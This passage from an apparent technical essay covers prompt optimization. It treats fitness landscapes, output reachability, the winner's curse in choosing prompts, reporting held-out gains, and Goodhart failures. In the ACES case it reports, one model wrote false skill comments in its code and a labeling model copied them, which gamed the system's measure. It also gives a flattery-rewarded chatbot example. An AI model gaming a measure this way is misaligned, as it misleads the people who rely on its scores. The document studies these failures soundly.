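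Real landscapes certainly have structure, but the claim that they have no traps is much stronger, and the evidence for it is weak. A chemist who raises a reaction's yield from 40% to 80% usually doesn't know whether 95% was possible, so chemists would report much the same successes even if the landscape were full of fairly good traps. The fruit-fly experiments have a similar problem, because a population nudged off a low peak would climb back to it. The populations returned with different genes, which suggests a ridge of equally good solutions, but that ridge could be lower than the highest peak.

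Biologists also have direct reasons to expect traps. *Augmenting Biological Fitness Prediction Benchmarks with Landscapes Features from GraphFLA* (2025) explains that landscapes have many peaks only if mutations interact, and that widespread interactions can keep a population from reaching the highest one. For example, if two mutations each lower fitness from 1 to 0.9 on their own but raise it to 1.2 together, a population that picks up one mutation at a time will stay at 1.

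Russell and Rabitz's theory avoids this trap by assuming that genetic variation can produce any mix of genes in a population. The share of individuals with both mutations could then grow steadily from zero, and average fitness would rise throughout. In nature, an individual must first acquire both mutations, which may take an extremely long time. Zhdanov also points out that the explanations for chemistry and evolution rely on the faulty step in the "almost always" proof.

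### Which outputs a prompt can reach

The argument about traps doesn't apply to prompts. It relies on the chain rule, which requires arbitrarily small changes in the input, but the smallest possible change to a prompt replaces, adds or removes a whole token (a word or piece of a word that a model processes as a unit).

A prompt can still be a trap for a particular editing method if every edit the method allows would lower the score, so whether a prompt is a trap depends on the method as well as the task. An optimizer that changes one word at a time may get stuck often. An optimizer that asks a language model to rewrite the whole prompt can make much larger changes, so it may easily improve a prompt where the first one gets stuck.

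A separate question is whether any prompt could produce the wanted output. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, borrowed two definitions from control theory to study this. An output y is reachable from a text x if some prompt placed before x makes the model continue with y. For a collection of texts and wanted outputs, a model is k-ε controllable if

P(y is not reachable from x with a prompt of at most k tokens) ≤ ε

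where P is the probability for a randomly chosen pair from the collection. If prompts of up to ten tokens can reach 97% of the wanted outputs, then k is 10 and ε (epsilon) is 0.03.

They tested three open models on passages from Wikipedia, searching for prompts of up to ten tokens that would make the model output a chosen token. When that token was the passage's real next token, the search succeeded at least 97% of the time. When it was one of the 75 tokens the model considered most likely, the search succeeded at least 85% of the time. For tokens drawn from the model's whole vocabulary, it succeeded 46% of the time on Falcon-7b. Prompts of four tokens or fewer were enough to make some of the least likely tokens the most likely.

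These figures are lower bounds, as Nosrati and colleagues also explain, because a failed search doesn't prove that no prompt exists. Proving that an output is unreachable takes a mathematical argument. Bhargava and colleagues found one for a single self-attention layer, the part of a model in which tokens exchange information. The wanted output is unreachable if, for any token of the fixed text,

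‖Y⊥‖ > kγ

The left side measures how far the fixed text pushes the layer's output for that token away from the wanted direction. A prompt of k tokens can cancel at most kγ of that push, where γ depends on the layer's parameters, the fixed text and the largest allowed size of the inputs. A longer prompt can cancel more. The theorem covers one layer and a language model has many, so we can't use it to prove that a chatbot will never produce a particular answer.

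Even if a good prompt exists, it may be very hard to find. Bhargava and colleagues searched for prompts of four or more tokens using GCG, which needs access to the model's parameters. A customer who can only send queries can't use GCG, and Falcon's vocabulary of 65,536 tokens allows about 10^48 possible prompts of ten tokens.

The team also looked for a separate prompt for each passage, and each prompt had to control only one token. A task prompt has to work on every question and often guide a long answer, so the 97% figure gives almost no indication of how much a prompt optimizer could improve a score.

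*GenCtrl* (2026) uses a stricter test, estimating from samples which outputs a user can obtain from any starting point. It reports that current language and image models are seldom controllable on simple tasks. This is compatible with the high figures from Bhargava and colleagues, since controlling one token after a given passage is much easier than getting an output regardless of what came before.

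### Measuring the landscape of prompts

Since written criticism doesn't behave like a gradient, Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, treat prompt optimization as black-box search and measure the landscape directly. They used a language model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings end up close together. They then compared the scores of pairs of prompts at different distances. In the curve they fitted, the correlation between two prompts' scores falls with their distance d as

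ρ(d) = e^(−d/a)

The number a is called the range. A small range means a rugged landscape, where a prompt's score is a poor predictor of its neighbors' scores.

They also compared three ways of writing new prompts. The first gives a language model the best prompt so far, with a summary of its errors, and asks for varied rewrites. The second is a genetic algorithm that also combines pairs of good prompts. The third, SAGE, has a team of AI agents write code to analyze the errors before proposing a change. Each search ran for ten rounds with three new prompts per round and replaced the best prompt only when a new one scored higher.

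| Task | Questions in the final test | Range | Score without optimization | Error-guided rewriting | Genetic algorithm | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula (financial calculations) | 200 | 0.174 | 67.5 | 85.5 | 85.5 | 86.5 |
| FiNER (labeling financial terms) | 441 | 0.663 | 70.7 | 77.5 | 76.2 | 76.5 |
| AppWorld (tasks in everyday apps) | 168 | 0.180 | 63.7 | 78.0 | 79.8 | 79.2 |

FiNER's landscape is much smoother than those of Formula and AppWorld. The correlation between the scores of prompts at a distance of 0.3 is 0.64 on FiNER but less than 0.2 on the other two. These measurements cover only 58 to 96 prompts per task, all of which had been among the best at some stage of a search, so the rest of the landscape may look different. Even on a smooth landscape, a search can get stuck on a broad, gentle hill that is lower than the one next to it.

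Zhu and colleagues conclude that no strategy is best on every task and that ruggedness alone isn't enough to predict which will win. Formula and AppWorld are about equally rugged, yet SAGE won on Formula and the genetic algorithm won on AppWorld. They suggest that SAGE's detailed analysis helps most when one reasoning error leads to another, as happens on Formula.

The differences between the strategies are too small to support this explanation. SAGE leads on Formula by two questions out of 200, and the genetic algorithm leads SAGE on AppWorld by about one task out of 168. Each score is an average of three runs, but all three runs used the same questions. The gains over the original prompt, between 5.5 and 19 points, are much clearer. The simplest reading is that all three strategies worked about equally well. They used the same language model to write prompts and the same rule for keeping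 them, which may have mattered more than how they analyzed the errors.

The no-free-lunch theorem, which Zhu and colleagues relate to their result, offers it little support. The theorem describes average performance over all possible landscapes, most of which have no pattern, while the prompts in these three tasks have measurable structure. One algorithm could therefore be best on all the tasks people care about without contradicting the theorem.

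Some searches with language models have harder landscapes than these. *Fitness Landscape of Large Language Model-Assisted Automated Algorithm Search* (2025) examines searches in which a model writes algorithms instead of prompts. Their landscapes were rugged, with many local optima of similar quality. On Mountain Car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car must get up a hill, most of the algorithms did badly, a few did very well, and almost none fell in between.

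### When every failure scores zero

If the score has no intermediate values, as in red-teaming scored only as success or failure, a search has no gradual improvement to follow. Most inputs fail and only a few succeed, so a search can fail without ever reaching a trap (a suboptimal local peak).

A combination lock shows how much feedback on partial progress matters. Four dials with ten digits each give 10,000 combinations. If each dial clicks at the right digit, anyone can open the lock in at most 40 tries by setting one dial at a time. If the lock gives no sign until all four digits are right, the target is just as reachable, but a search can't do better than guessing, and each random guess has a 1 in 10,000 chance.

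If each independent try succeeds with probability p, the chance that n tries all fail is

(1 − p)^n

If each try has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, a thousand tries will all fail about 90% of the time. Roughly 6,900 tries give an even chance of at least one success, and about 30,000 give a 95% chance.

A thousand failures are therefore good evidence only against fairly high success rates. If the true rate were 0.3%, a thousand tries would all fail about 5% of the time, so a rate well above that is unlikely. A rate of 1 in 10,000 is compatible with the result and can still matter a great deal, because a developer who makes a thousand tries will probably see no successes, while attackers who make a million should expect about 100. The 100 failed random-string attempts in Saban's browser tests are even weaker evidence, because a true success rate of 3% would still produce 100 failures about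 5% of the time.

The formula also assumes the tries are independent. If a thousand attacks are variations on one bad idea, they may fail for the same reason and count as only a handful of independent ones.

Testing each input several times can reveal some slope, because an attack that works 5% of the time is better than one that never works. But ten runs of that attack will all fail about 60% of the time, so the search may discard it. A developer can also give partial credit, for example by counting how many steps of a planted instruction an agent carries out. This works like the clicks of the lock if the early steps lead toward the last one. If they don't, partial credit can trap the search at an attack that always completes the first two steps but can't be improved to complete the third.

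## Checking that a gain holds on new cases

A prompt can get the highest score in a search without being any better than the others. Suppose 20 prompts would each get 80% of all possible questions right, and a developer tests each one on its own random sample of 50. Each score will typically be off by 5.7 points, and the highest of the 20 will be about 90% on average. A developer who keeps that prompt and reports its score will typically overstate its accuracy on new questions by about 10 points.

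This is the winner's curse. Each test was fair, but choosing the highest score favors prompts whose test questions happened to suit them.

### How large the bias is

Suppose a search tests k equally good candidates on n questions each, and individual results have a spread of σ. Each score is the true yield plus an error of typical size σ/√n, so the highest score is the true yield plus the largest of k errors. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the winning score is too high by an average of

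bias = (σ/√n) × κ(k)

where κ(k) (kappa) is the expected value of the largest of k draws from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and spread 1. For the largest draw to be z, one of the k draws must land on z and the other k − 1 must fall below it, which gives

κ(k) = ∫ z · k · φ(z) · Φ(z)^(k−1) dz

Here φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z, and Φ(z) is the chance that a draw falls below z.

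Papers often replace κ(k) with √(2 ln k), which is an upper bound on it. For any positive t, the average of e^(t × largest draw) is at least e^(tκ). It is also at most k·e^(t²/2), the sum of the averages of e^(t × draw) for the k draws. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives κ ≤ (ln k)/t + t/2. The right side is smallest when t = √(2 ln k), where it equals √(2 ln k).

| Candidates (k) | Exact κ(k) | √(2 ln k) |
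|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.67 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.45 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 |

The bias grows slowly with the number of candidates. Going from 20 to 100 candidates raises it by about a third, while testing each candidate on four times as many questions halves it.

Real searches often inflate the winner's score less than this, because their candidates are neither equally good nor independent. In *The Price of Choosing Examples*, Li and Long (2026) prove an upper limit on this bias when choosing from a fixed list of prompts, even if the errors are related. For right-or-wrong questions, the limit equals the formula above with √(2 ln k) and the largest possible spread, σ = 0.5. With 64 prompts and 64 questions, it is 18 points. They also tested two models on sorting bank customers' messages by topic, repeatedly picking the best of 64 prompts on 64 messages. The winner's score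 was too high by an average of 2.3 points for one model and 2.8 for the other. With 16 messages, the bias was between 5 and 6 points for both.

### A 6-point gain that shrank to 0.4

Giummarra and colleagues applied the approximation to a search by SkillOpt, the optimizer that edits a document of instructions. SkillOpt scored 20 edited versions on the same 50 competition mathematics questions. The difference in score between the chosen version and the original had a spread of 0.24 across questions, so σ/√n is 0.24/√50, or 3.4 points. The estimated bias is 8.3 points with the approximation and 6.3 with the exact κ.

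A simulation agrees with the exact value. The team took the real differences, subtracted their average, flipped their signs at random and kept the best of 20 results. Over 20,000 repetitions, the median apparent gain was 6.2 points, although no version was truly better.

SkillOpt's gain on the selection set was 6.0 points, about what luck alone would produce. On 250 new questions, the gain was 0.4 points. The final document included a fact about distances in a regular octahedron and a shortcut for the triangle with sides 8, 15 and 17, both apparently taken from particular training problems.

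The same calculation is possible for all four of the study's searches with the model DeepSeek V4 Flash:

| Search | Selection questions | Candidates | Gain expected from luck | Gain on selection set | Gain on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillOpt, mathematics | 50 | 20 | 6.3 | 6.0 | 0.4 |
| SkillOpt, HotpotQA | 100 | 20 | 6.0 | 0.8 | −6.2 |
| GEPA, HotpotQA | 100 | 9 | 2.7 | 1.3 | −0.8 |
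| GEPA, mathematics | 100 | 3 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 4.4 |

(The GEPA rows use the study's combined score, which also counts format and whether the model answered at all.)

GEPA's mathematics gain, from a prompt for Qwen3.8-27B, was the only one well above the luck estimate and the only one that persisted on new questions. The harmful HotpotQA edit added an instruction to include qualifying phrases, so the model would answer "8,211 at the 2010 census" when the answer key had just "8,211". That instruction raised the selection score by 0.8 points, far too little to distinguish from noise.

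The luck estimate is still only a rough guide. When SkillOpt worked on mathematics with Qwen, its selection score again rose by 6 points on 50 questions, but this time 3.6 points remained on new ones. (That gain is not statistically significant after allowing for the number of comparisons in the study.)

The study's most dramatic reversal came on HotpotQA with Qwen, where SkillOpt gained 15.6 points on the selection set but lost 3.2 on new questions. The winner's curse is probably not the cause, because the chosen version scored no higher on the selection set (77.6) than on the new questions (78.9). The two changes were measured from different baselines. SkillOpt's search started from a version that scored only 62.0 on the selection set, while the final comparison used a plain prompt that scored 82.2 on the new questions. Much of the 15.6-point gain may have been recovery from a poor start.

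### Loops that keep rewriting the winner

A prompt optimizer usually makes a series of choices, each starting from the last winner. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026), a model writes K new versions of the current prompt, scores them on the selection set, and replaces the current prompt if the best version scores higher, a rule called greedy acceptance.

Their model of a single round is

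measured gain = true gain + shared error + own error

The shared error arises because all the rewrites are compared with the same current prompt on the same questions. If the current prompt scored low there by chance, every rewrite looks better than it is, but none gains an advantage over the others. Each rewrite also has its own error, and only this error can make one rewrite beat the others by luck. In the experiments, it made up 44–60% of the total variance. If the proportion was similar in SkillOpt's mathematics search, the gain expected from luck falls from 6.3 points to between 4.2 and 4.9.

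True gains also differ. Let s be their spread and e the spread of the own errors. The winner's measured lead over the average rewrite is then √(s² + e²) × κ(K), and on average only a fraction h² of that lead is real, where

h² = s² / (s² + e²)

The rest, (1 − h²) × √(s² + e²) × κ(K), is the winner's curse. If the rewrites are equally good, s is zero and this becomes the earlier formula. If s and e are both 5 points and K is 4, the winner leads the average rewrite by about 7.3 points, and half of that lead is luck.

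Keeping only apparent improvements makes the bias worse when most rewrites are bad. Suppose every rewrite truly lowers accuracy by 5 points and the standard error of the measurement is also 5 points. About 16% of rewrites will still appear to improve accuracy, by an average of 2.6 points.

Most rewrites in the experiments did indeed fail to improve on the existing prompt. Hu and Tang had small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for three tasks: sorting questions by the kind of answer they ask for (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages (Banking77), and school mathematics (GSM8K). In one set of runs, they also scored every rewrite on 600 held-out questions. The starting instruction was a single sentence, and on TREC the first rewrites usually improved on it. After the first round, only 4–39% of rewrites beat the prompt they were meant to replace, depending on the model and task. The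 average rewrite lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 13.5 points. Using a stronger model to write the prompts changed these figures little.

The model predicted the size of the winner's curse in these runs fairly well. When the team picked winners using only 16 questions, between 1% and 51% of a winner's lead over its rivals was real.

The main experiment had a plan fixed in advance and ran eight searches for each combination of model, task and selection-set size. Inflation here means a final prompt's score on the selection set minus its accuracy on the held-out questions:

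| Model and task | Held-out gain, 16 selection questions | Inflation, 16 questions | Held-out gain, 256 questions | Inflation, 256 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B model, TREC | 13.7 | 17.3 | 24.2 | 1.4 |
| 7B model, TREC | 14.0 | 16.6 | 20.4 | 1.3 |
| 1.5B model, Banking77 | −0.6 | 13.2 | −0.5 | 2.7 |
| 1.5B model, GSM8K | 1.5 | 19.6 | 3.1 | 4.9 |

The final score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 questions and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. This reduction was statistically significant in every row except Banking77, where it narrowly missed significance. On Banking77, scores in the 16-question searches rose by 12.5 points even though the prompts got slightly worse.

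More precise measurement also produced better prompts on TREC, but the larger set had an advantage because each search with 256 questions used 16 times as many evaluations. On the other two tasks, good rewrites were so rare that more precise measurement could not help much.

### Fresh molecules and fresh questions

A laser search avoids part of this problem because each shot hits new molecules, so the search can't tailor the pulse to the peculiarities of particular ones.

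The winner's curse still affects the readings. In the ultracold rubidium experiment, a lower ion count was better, and each score had an error of at least 12%. The best of 31 equally good pulses would therefore have given a reading about 25% below its true average by chance, and the whole search lowered the signal by only about 30%. Measuring the winning pulse again removes this bias because the second reading has new molecules and new noise, but retesting a winning prompt on the same questions does not, because much of its luck comes from which questions were chosen.

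A pulse can still be overfitted to the apparatus. Testing it on fresh molecules won't reveal this, because the apparatus stays the same from shot to shot. The laboratory equivalent of a held-out set is a test on another day or with another laser, depending on when or where the experimenter wants to use the pulse.

A prompt search could imitate the laboratory by drawing new selection questions for every generation. When Hu and Tang tried this on TREC with 64 questions at a time, the final gain was 14.4 points, compared with 21.3 when the search reused its questions. Over three runs of each kind, the searches with new questions replaced their prompt 33 times, compared with 16, and 39% of the replacements were harmful, compared with 25%. The evidence is weak because there were so few runs and because those with new questions had fewer usable rewrites per generation. Liu and colleagues had also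 seen a small loss with this approach.

Hu and Tang call their hypothesized explanation lock-in. Suppose the current prompt is truly 70% accurate but scored 80% on the selection set. On new questions, a rewrite that is truly 65% accurate needs only five points of luck to replace it. On the old questions, it needs 15, because the current prompt keeps its score of 80%. Reusing the questions therefore keeps out many bad rewrites, but it can also keep out good ones, since a rewrite that is truly 75% accurate would normally lose to the recorded 80%.

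Some of the evidence fits. With 16 selection questions, the measured gains from first-generation replacements were too high by 9.1 points on average, almost exactly the 9.0 that the model predicts. When the replaced prompt had already won on the same questions, the gains were too high by only 5.2 points, whereas the model, which assumes new questions, predicts 9.7. But the experiment did not isolate the cause. A rewrite often resembles the prompt it came from, so it may inherit some of the same luck, and then the bar is lower than in the example.

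It is also unclear whether lock-in does any harm. In the last ten generations, 14% of the rewrites seemed to improve held-out accuracy by up to 1.8 points, and the search accepted almost none of them. But the held-out measurement has an error of about 1.8 points, so many of these improvements may not be real.

### Gains inside GEPA and MIPROv2

Hu and Tang also measured two established optimizers, GEPA and MIPROv2, on the same held-out questions, using the newer model Qwen3.5-4B. They compared the gain on the selection set with the gain on new questions:

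| Optimizer and starting prompt | Task | Selection gain, 16 questions | Held-out gain, 16 questions | Selection gain, 256 questions | Held-out gain, 256 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, one sentence | TREC | 45.0 | 18.5 | 17.0 | 19.0 |
| GEPA, one sentence | Banking77 | 22.5 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 0.8 |
| GEPA, an earlier GEPA result | TREC | 25.0 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| GEPA, an earlier GEPA result | Banking77 | 25.0 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
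| MIPROv2, one sentence | TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, one sentence | Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

The third and fourth rows are the most relevant to anyone who already has a decent prompt. With 16 selection questions, GEPA seemed to improve such prompts by 25 points, but the real improvements were 1.6 and 4.1 points. In a shorter set of searches on GSM8K, where the model already got 95% right, prompts selected with 16 questions seemed to be 6.2 points better but were actually 0.9 points worse.

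Even so, GEPA found equally good prompts with the small set. With the same 2,250 rollouts in each of the first two rows, its pool grew to 91 prompts when the selection set had 16 questions, but only 9 when it had 256. Trying more prompts made up for measuring each one less accurately, as in the comparisons by Liu and colleagues and by Zhou and Cheng. A small selection set can thus be reasonable when the search budget is limited, even though its scores are useless for reporting the result.

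MIPROv2 benefited more from the larger set because it writes nearly all its instructions beforehand and then chooses among them. More questions helped it choose better, and on TREC the larger set gave the better prompt in all five pairs of runs. But the runs with the larger set also used 16 times as many rollouts, because each of the 24 trials used the full selection set.

Agrawal and colleagues measured their published gains for GEPA on separate test questions, so none of this undermines those results. It does apply to the scores the software displays while it runs, which are often the only ones a user looks at.

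### When the prompt contains the answers

A prompt optimizer can also copy answers into the prompt. Li and Long tested this with answers from the selection set. Their task used made-up labels whose meaning a model could not guess. The search could choose prompts containing 0, 2, 4 or 8 of the selection questions with their answers. Selected prompts with more of these examples scored higher on the selection set but lower on new questions. In an easier version of the task, every prompt scored perfectly on both sets, so copied answers gave no advantage.

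Copied answers also appeared in a much larger test, but there they do not seem to have caused the inflation. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) used GEPA on an agent that searches documents and writes reports with citations. The reward ranged from 0 for a wrong answer to 1, and otherwise depended mostly on whether the cited pages existed and supported the claims. GEPA had 24 tasks for feedback and 24 for selection. The held-out set had 500 tasks on 254 topics, and no topic appeared in more than one of the three sets.

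The reward rose by 0.202 on the selection set, from 0.672 to 0.874, and by 0.079 on the held-out set, from 0.702 to 0.781. The held-out gain is clearly above zero (95% confidence interval 0.051 to 0.107), but it is only about 39% of the gain in the optimizer's own scores on the selection set.

Nearly half of the winning prompt was training questions with their answers. Lumer and colleagues therefore ran the agent again on the 24 training tasks, where copied answers should have helped most. The winning prompt gained only 0.090 there, hardly more than on unfamiliar topics, and the share of correct answers did not change. The copied answers were also unlikely to have raised the selection score, because the selection tasks were about other topics.

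Lumer and colleagues instead attribute the gap to selection on a small, noisy set, and the winner's curse formula supports this explanation. The held-out results imply that the change in reward varied between tasks with a standard deviation of about 0.32, so an average over 24 tasks is typically off by 0.065. GEPA tested six rewrites, and κ(6) is 1.27, so if the rewrites had been equally good, the best would have looked about 0.083 better than it was. The actual gap between the two gains was 0.123, and the remaining 0.04 is within the ordinary error of a 24-task score.

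Two more runs of the whole search gave held-out gains of 0.130 and 0.112, so the improvement was not specific to one run. The gap between the gain on the cases used in the search and the held-out gain varied much more, from 0.034 to 0.160, as it also would by chance.

Gains seemed to transfer better when the feedback was separate comments on each part of the reward rather than a single number. With comments, the average gain was 0.118 on the selection set and 0.075 on 120 new tasks. With a single number, the average gain was 0.040 on the selection set, and the score on new tasks fell by 0.021. Each average comes from just two searches. A plausible explanation is that a comment such as "this page does not support the claim" suggests a rule that also applies to other topics, while a single number doesn't show what to change.

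### Stricter rules for accepting a change

If greedy acceptance keeps rewrites that scored well only by chance, a stricter rule should reject them. Hu and Tang compared three stricter rules with greedy acceptance in complete searches.

McNemar's test uses only the questions that one prompt gets right and the other gets wrong. It accepts the new prompt if fair coin flips would rarely give it such a large share of these questions. At the usual 5% level, a rewrite that loses none of them must win at least five, since five heads in a row has a probability of 1/32. With 16 questions, few rewrites do this. In 32 searches, the test accepted only three changes, while greedy acceptance accepted 69.

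Select-then-confirm splits the selection set in half, picks the rewrite that scores best on one half, and accepts it only if it also beats the current prompt on the other. Lucky scores on the first half therefore don't help a rewrite pass the second, but each decision uses half as many questions.

A Bayesian threshold uses knowledge of how good rewrites usually are. If their true gains average μ with a spread of s, and the measurement error is e and independent between rewrites, the best single decision is to accept only when the measured gain exceeds

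τ = −μ × e² / s²

Suppose the average rewrite lowers accuracy by 5 points, and s and e are also 5 points. A rewrite is then likely to be an improvement only if it appears more than 5 points better. Greedy acceptance, which uses a threshold of zero, is optimal only if the average rewrite does not lower accuracy. Hu and Tang estimated μ and s from a pilot run with a large held-out set, and adjusted the rule for shared errors.

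With 16 selection questions, the final held-out gains differed from those of greedy acceptance by these amounts:

| Rule | 1.5B, TREC | 7B, TREC | 1.5B, Banking77 | 1.5B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McNemar's test | −7.4 | −12.3 | +0.6 | −1.5 |
| Select-then-confirm | +2.1 | −6.4 | −1.7 | −0.4 |
| Bayesian threshold | −1.3 | −2.5 | +1.1 | −5.7 |

No rule beat greedy acceptance overall, and the averages with 64 questions were also slightly worse. McNemar's test did the most harm on TREC, where many early rewrites were real improvements but there was too little data for the test to detect them. On Banking77, almost no rewrites helped, so leaving the prompt unchanged worked well. The Bayesian threshold averaged 2.1 points below greedy acceptance, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.3 points below to 0.1 above, so it is unlikely to have a substantial overall benefit in these settings.

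The Bayesian threshold had worked in isolated decisions. When the team replayed single choices on 16 new questions, it beat greedy acceptance by 0.77 points per decision, mainly because it accepted 8% of changes instead of 44%. In a complete search with reused questions, lock-in may already make greedy acceptance cautious, so a stricter rule would have fewer mistakes to prevent. That would explain the difference, but the lock-in hypothesis is unconfirmed.

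Another approach is the reusable holdout, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2015 for analysts who want to consult the same held-out data many times. The analyst sees only filtered answers with random noise added, so each answer reveals little about individual data points. This protection requires a fairly large dataset, because the noise must be small compared with the effects of interest. None of the experiments described here tested a reusable holdout in a prompt search, and with 16 or 50 questions the added noise would probably hide most gains.

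Li and Long tested a related method that chooses the final prompt partly at random, favoring prompts with better scores. The choice then depends less on the luck of the selection set, so a mathematical guarantee on the error rate can be tighter. With 64 prompts and 64 questions, the method guaranteed an average error rate of at most 29.2% for one model, compared with 32.4% for taking the best-scoring prompt. But the actual error rates on new questions were within one percentage point of each other.

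Larger selection sets are the only remedy here that clearly reduced inflation without blocking useful changes, but they require many more evaluations. For reporting a result, a small separate test requires far fewer. Hu and Tang calculated the effect of scoring only the starting and current prompts on 64 questions that the search never used. For searches with 16 selection questions, this takes 128 evaluations, a tenth as many as the search itself. It removes the average bias of 10.8 points and reduces the typical error of the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. The average true gain in those searches was only 6.2 points, however, so 64 questions are enough to expose a grossly inflated result but not to measure a modest one.

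### How to report a gain

A held-out set stays reliable only while it plays no part in choosing the prompt. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026) gives a small example from a panel of three AI judges that decide whether a text supports a claim. Two revised sets of prompts each got 16 of 24 development questions right. On 120 held-out questions, one scored 59.2% and the other 50.8%, while the original prompts scored 53.3%. Because the development scores were tied, they did not show that one revision was an improvement and the other possibly worse than the original.

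The better revision corrected seven of the original's mistakes and introduced none. Seven fair coin flips would all land the same way with probability 2 × (1/2)^7, or 1.6%. But Ji had compared seven alternatives on the same 120 questions, so the best result is subject to the winner's curse. The standard cautious correction multiplies the probability by seven, giving 11%, which is no longer significant. On a second set of 120 questions, the revision showed a gain of 5.0 points (p = 0.031). This is better evidence because the revision had already been chosen. However, repeated tests of the original prompts also varied by about 3.3 points.

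The following procedure avoids these problems:

1. Set aside the held-out questions before the search starts, and keep related questions together. If two questions come from the same document, both belong on the same side of the split. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, did this with medical notes. They divided their data by consultation and fixed a held-out set of 47 consultations before their main prompt search began.

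2. Decide how many held-out questions the claim needs. If the difference between two prompts has a spread of σ across questions, the 95% confidence interval extends about 2σ/√m either side of the measured gain, where m is the number of held-out questions. With σ = 0.3, measuring a gain to within 4 points takes about 220 questions.

3. Run the search, and record how many candidates it scored and on how many selection questions. Anyone can then use the formula (σ/√n) × κ(k) to estimate how much of the apparent gain luck could explain.

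4. Choose one final prompt using the selection scores alone. If several finalists go on to the held-out set and the best one wins, that set has become another selection set, and the winner needs a new test.

5. Score the starting prompt and the final prompt on the same held-out questions. The starting prompt should be the one people would otherwise use.

6. Repeat the whole search several times if the claim is about the optimizer. A single search can establish that one prompt is better, but another run of the same optimizer may produce a worse one.

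7. Report the held-out gain with its confidence interval, and give the selection gain beside it. For the first search by Lumer and colleagues, that would be a gain of 0.079 on 500 held-out tasks (95% confidence interval 0.051 to 0.107), after a gain of 0.202 on the 24 tasks used to choose among seven candidates.

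## Checking that the yield still measures the target

A held-out set can't reveal a fault in the scoring itself. Suppose a judge gives confident answers higher marks whether or not they are correct. A prompt that makes a model sound more confident will then raise the score on the held-out set as well as the selection set, because the same judge marks both, even though the answers are no better.

How much damage Goodhart's law does here depends on what separates the yield from the target behavior, and on how hard the search pushes.

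### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, explain four kinds of failure, following a classification that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant published in 2018.

In regressional failure, the yield is the goal plus some unrelated error, so the input with the highest yield probably has an error in its favor. The winner's curse is one example. The error can also be permanent. If a judge happens to overrate the tone that one prompt produces, testing that prompt on more questions won't remove the error.

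In extremal failure, the yield tracks the goal over the ordinary range of inputs but not far outside it. For example, answers of 200 words may well be better than answers of 50, so a judge that rewards length will usually score the better answer higher. But a prompt optimizer can push the answers to 5,000 words, where the extra length only wastes the reader's time.

Causal failure occurs when the yield and the goal normally rise together, but the search finds inputs that raise only the yield. The ultracold rubidium search could have failed this way by emptying the trap, which lowers the ion count without exciting any molecules.

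In adversarial failure, part of the loop works against the measure. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from ACES, a system that fills a grid with programming puzzles requiring different skills. One language model wrote the puzzles and another labeled the skills each one needed. In a test that began with only three puzzles, the first model started adding comments that falsely listed skills the code didn't use, and the second model copied those skills into its labels. Mislabeled puzzles filled most of the grid. The loop rewarded the false comments whether or not the model had anything like an intention to deceive. The developers fixed the problem by showing the labeler only the code.

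Demski and Garrabrant expect regressional failures to appear first as optimization gets stronger, followed by causal, extremal and adversarial ones. A yield that measured the target well in a short search may therefore stop doing so in a longer one.

### Yield as goal plus error

The simplest model of a flawed measure is

J = G + X

where J is the yield, G (the goal) is how much of the target behavior an input really produces, and X is the error. Suppose G and X are independent and both follow bell curves across the candidates. Then the candidates with a yield of j have an average goal of

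E[G | J = j] = E[G] + (j − E[J]) × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(X))

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses this formula to describe regressional failure. If true quality has a spread of 10 points and the error has a spread of 5, the fraction at the end of the formula is 100/125, or 0.8. A prompt that scores 20 points above the mean then has an expected true quality 16 points above the mean. Searching harder still improves true quality, but by less than it raises the score.

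The fraction has the same form as h² in the winner's curse calculation. Testing on more questions could shrink the error in that calculation, but it would not change the error here, which comes from the measure itself.

Errors often depend on the goal, and Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extend the model to cover this. With a for Var(G), b for Var(X) and c for their covariance, each extra point of yield brings

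(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

points of goal. They show that the goal keeps rising if it varies more than the error does. If it varies less, the same formula can turn negative. Suppose users rate a chatbot's advice, and flattery raises the ratings while making the advice worse. If quality has a spread of 5 points, the error has a spread of 10 and their correlation is −0.8, then a is 25, b is 100 and c is −40. The result is −15/45, so every three points gained in the ratings cost one point of quality, even though both distributions are ordinary bell curves.

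### Why rare, large errors are worse

An error is heavy-tailed if extreme values are rare but far more common than under a bell curve. When the error is heavy-tailed, a very high yield is more likely to come from a huge error than from a very good input.

An invented example shows the effect. Suppose the quality of prompts follows a bell curve with a spread of 10 points. A judge scores 999 prompts in 1,000 exactly right, but something about the other one confuses it, and it adds 100 points regardless of quality. The search keeps only prompts that score above a cutoff:

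| Cutoff, in points above average quality | Share of kept prompts that confused the judge | Average true gain | Average true gain with a perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6% | 15.2 | 15.3 |
| 20 | 4% | 22.7 | 23.7 |
| 30 | 43% | 18.9 | 32.8 |
| 40 | 97% | 1.3 | 42.3 |
| 50 | Over 99.9% | 0.0 | 51.9 |

The fault has little effect on a mild search, but a strong search finds almost only prompts that the judge scores wrongly. The judge makes this mistake on one prompt in 1,000, while only one in 3.5 million is really 50 points better than average. The measured score rises steadily from the top of the table to the bottom.

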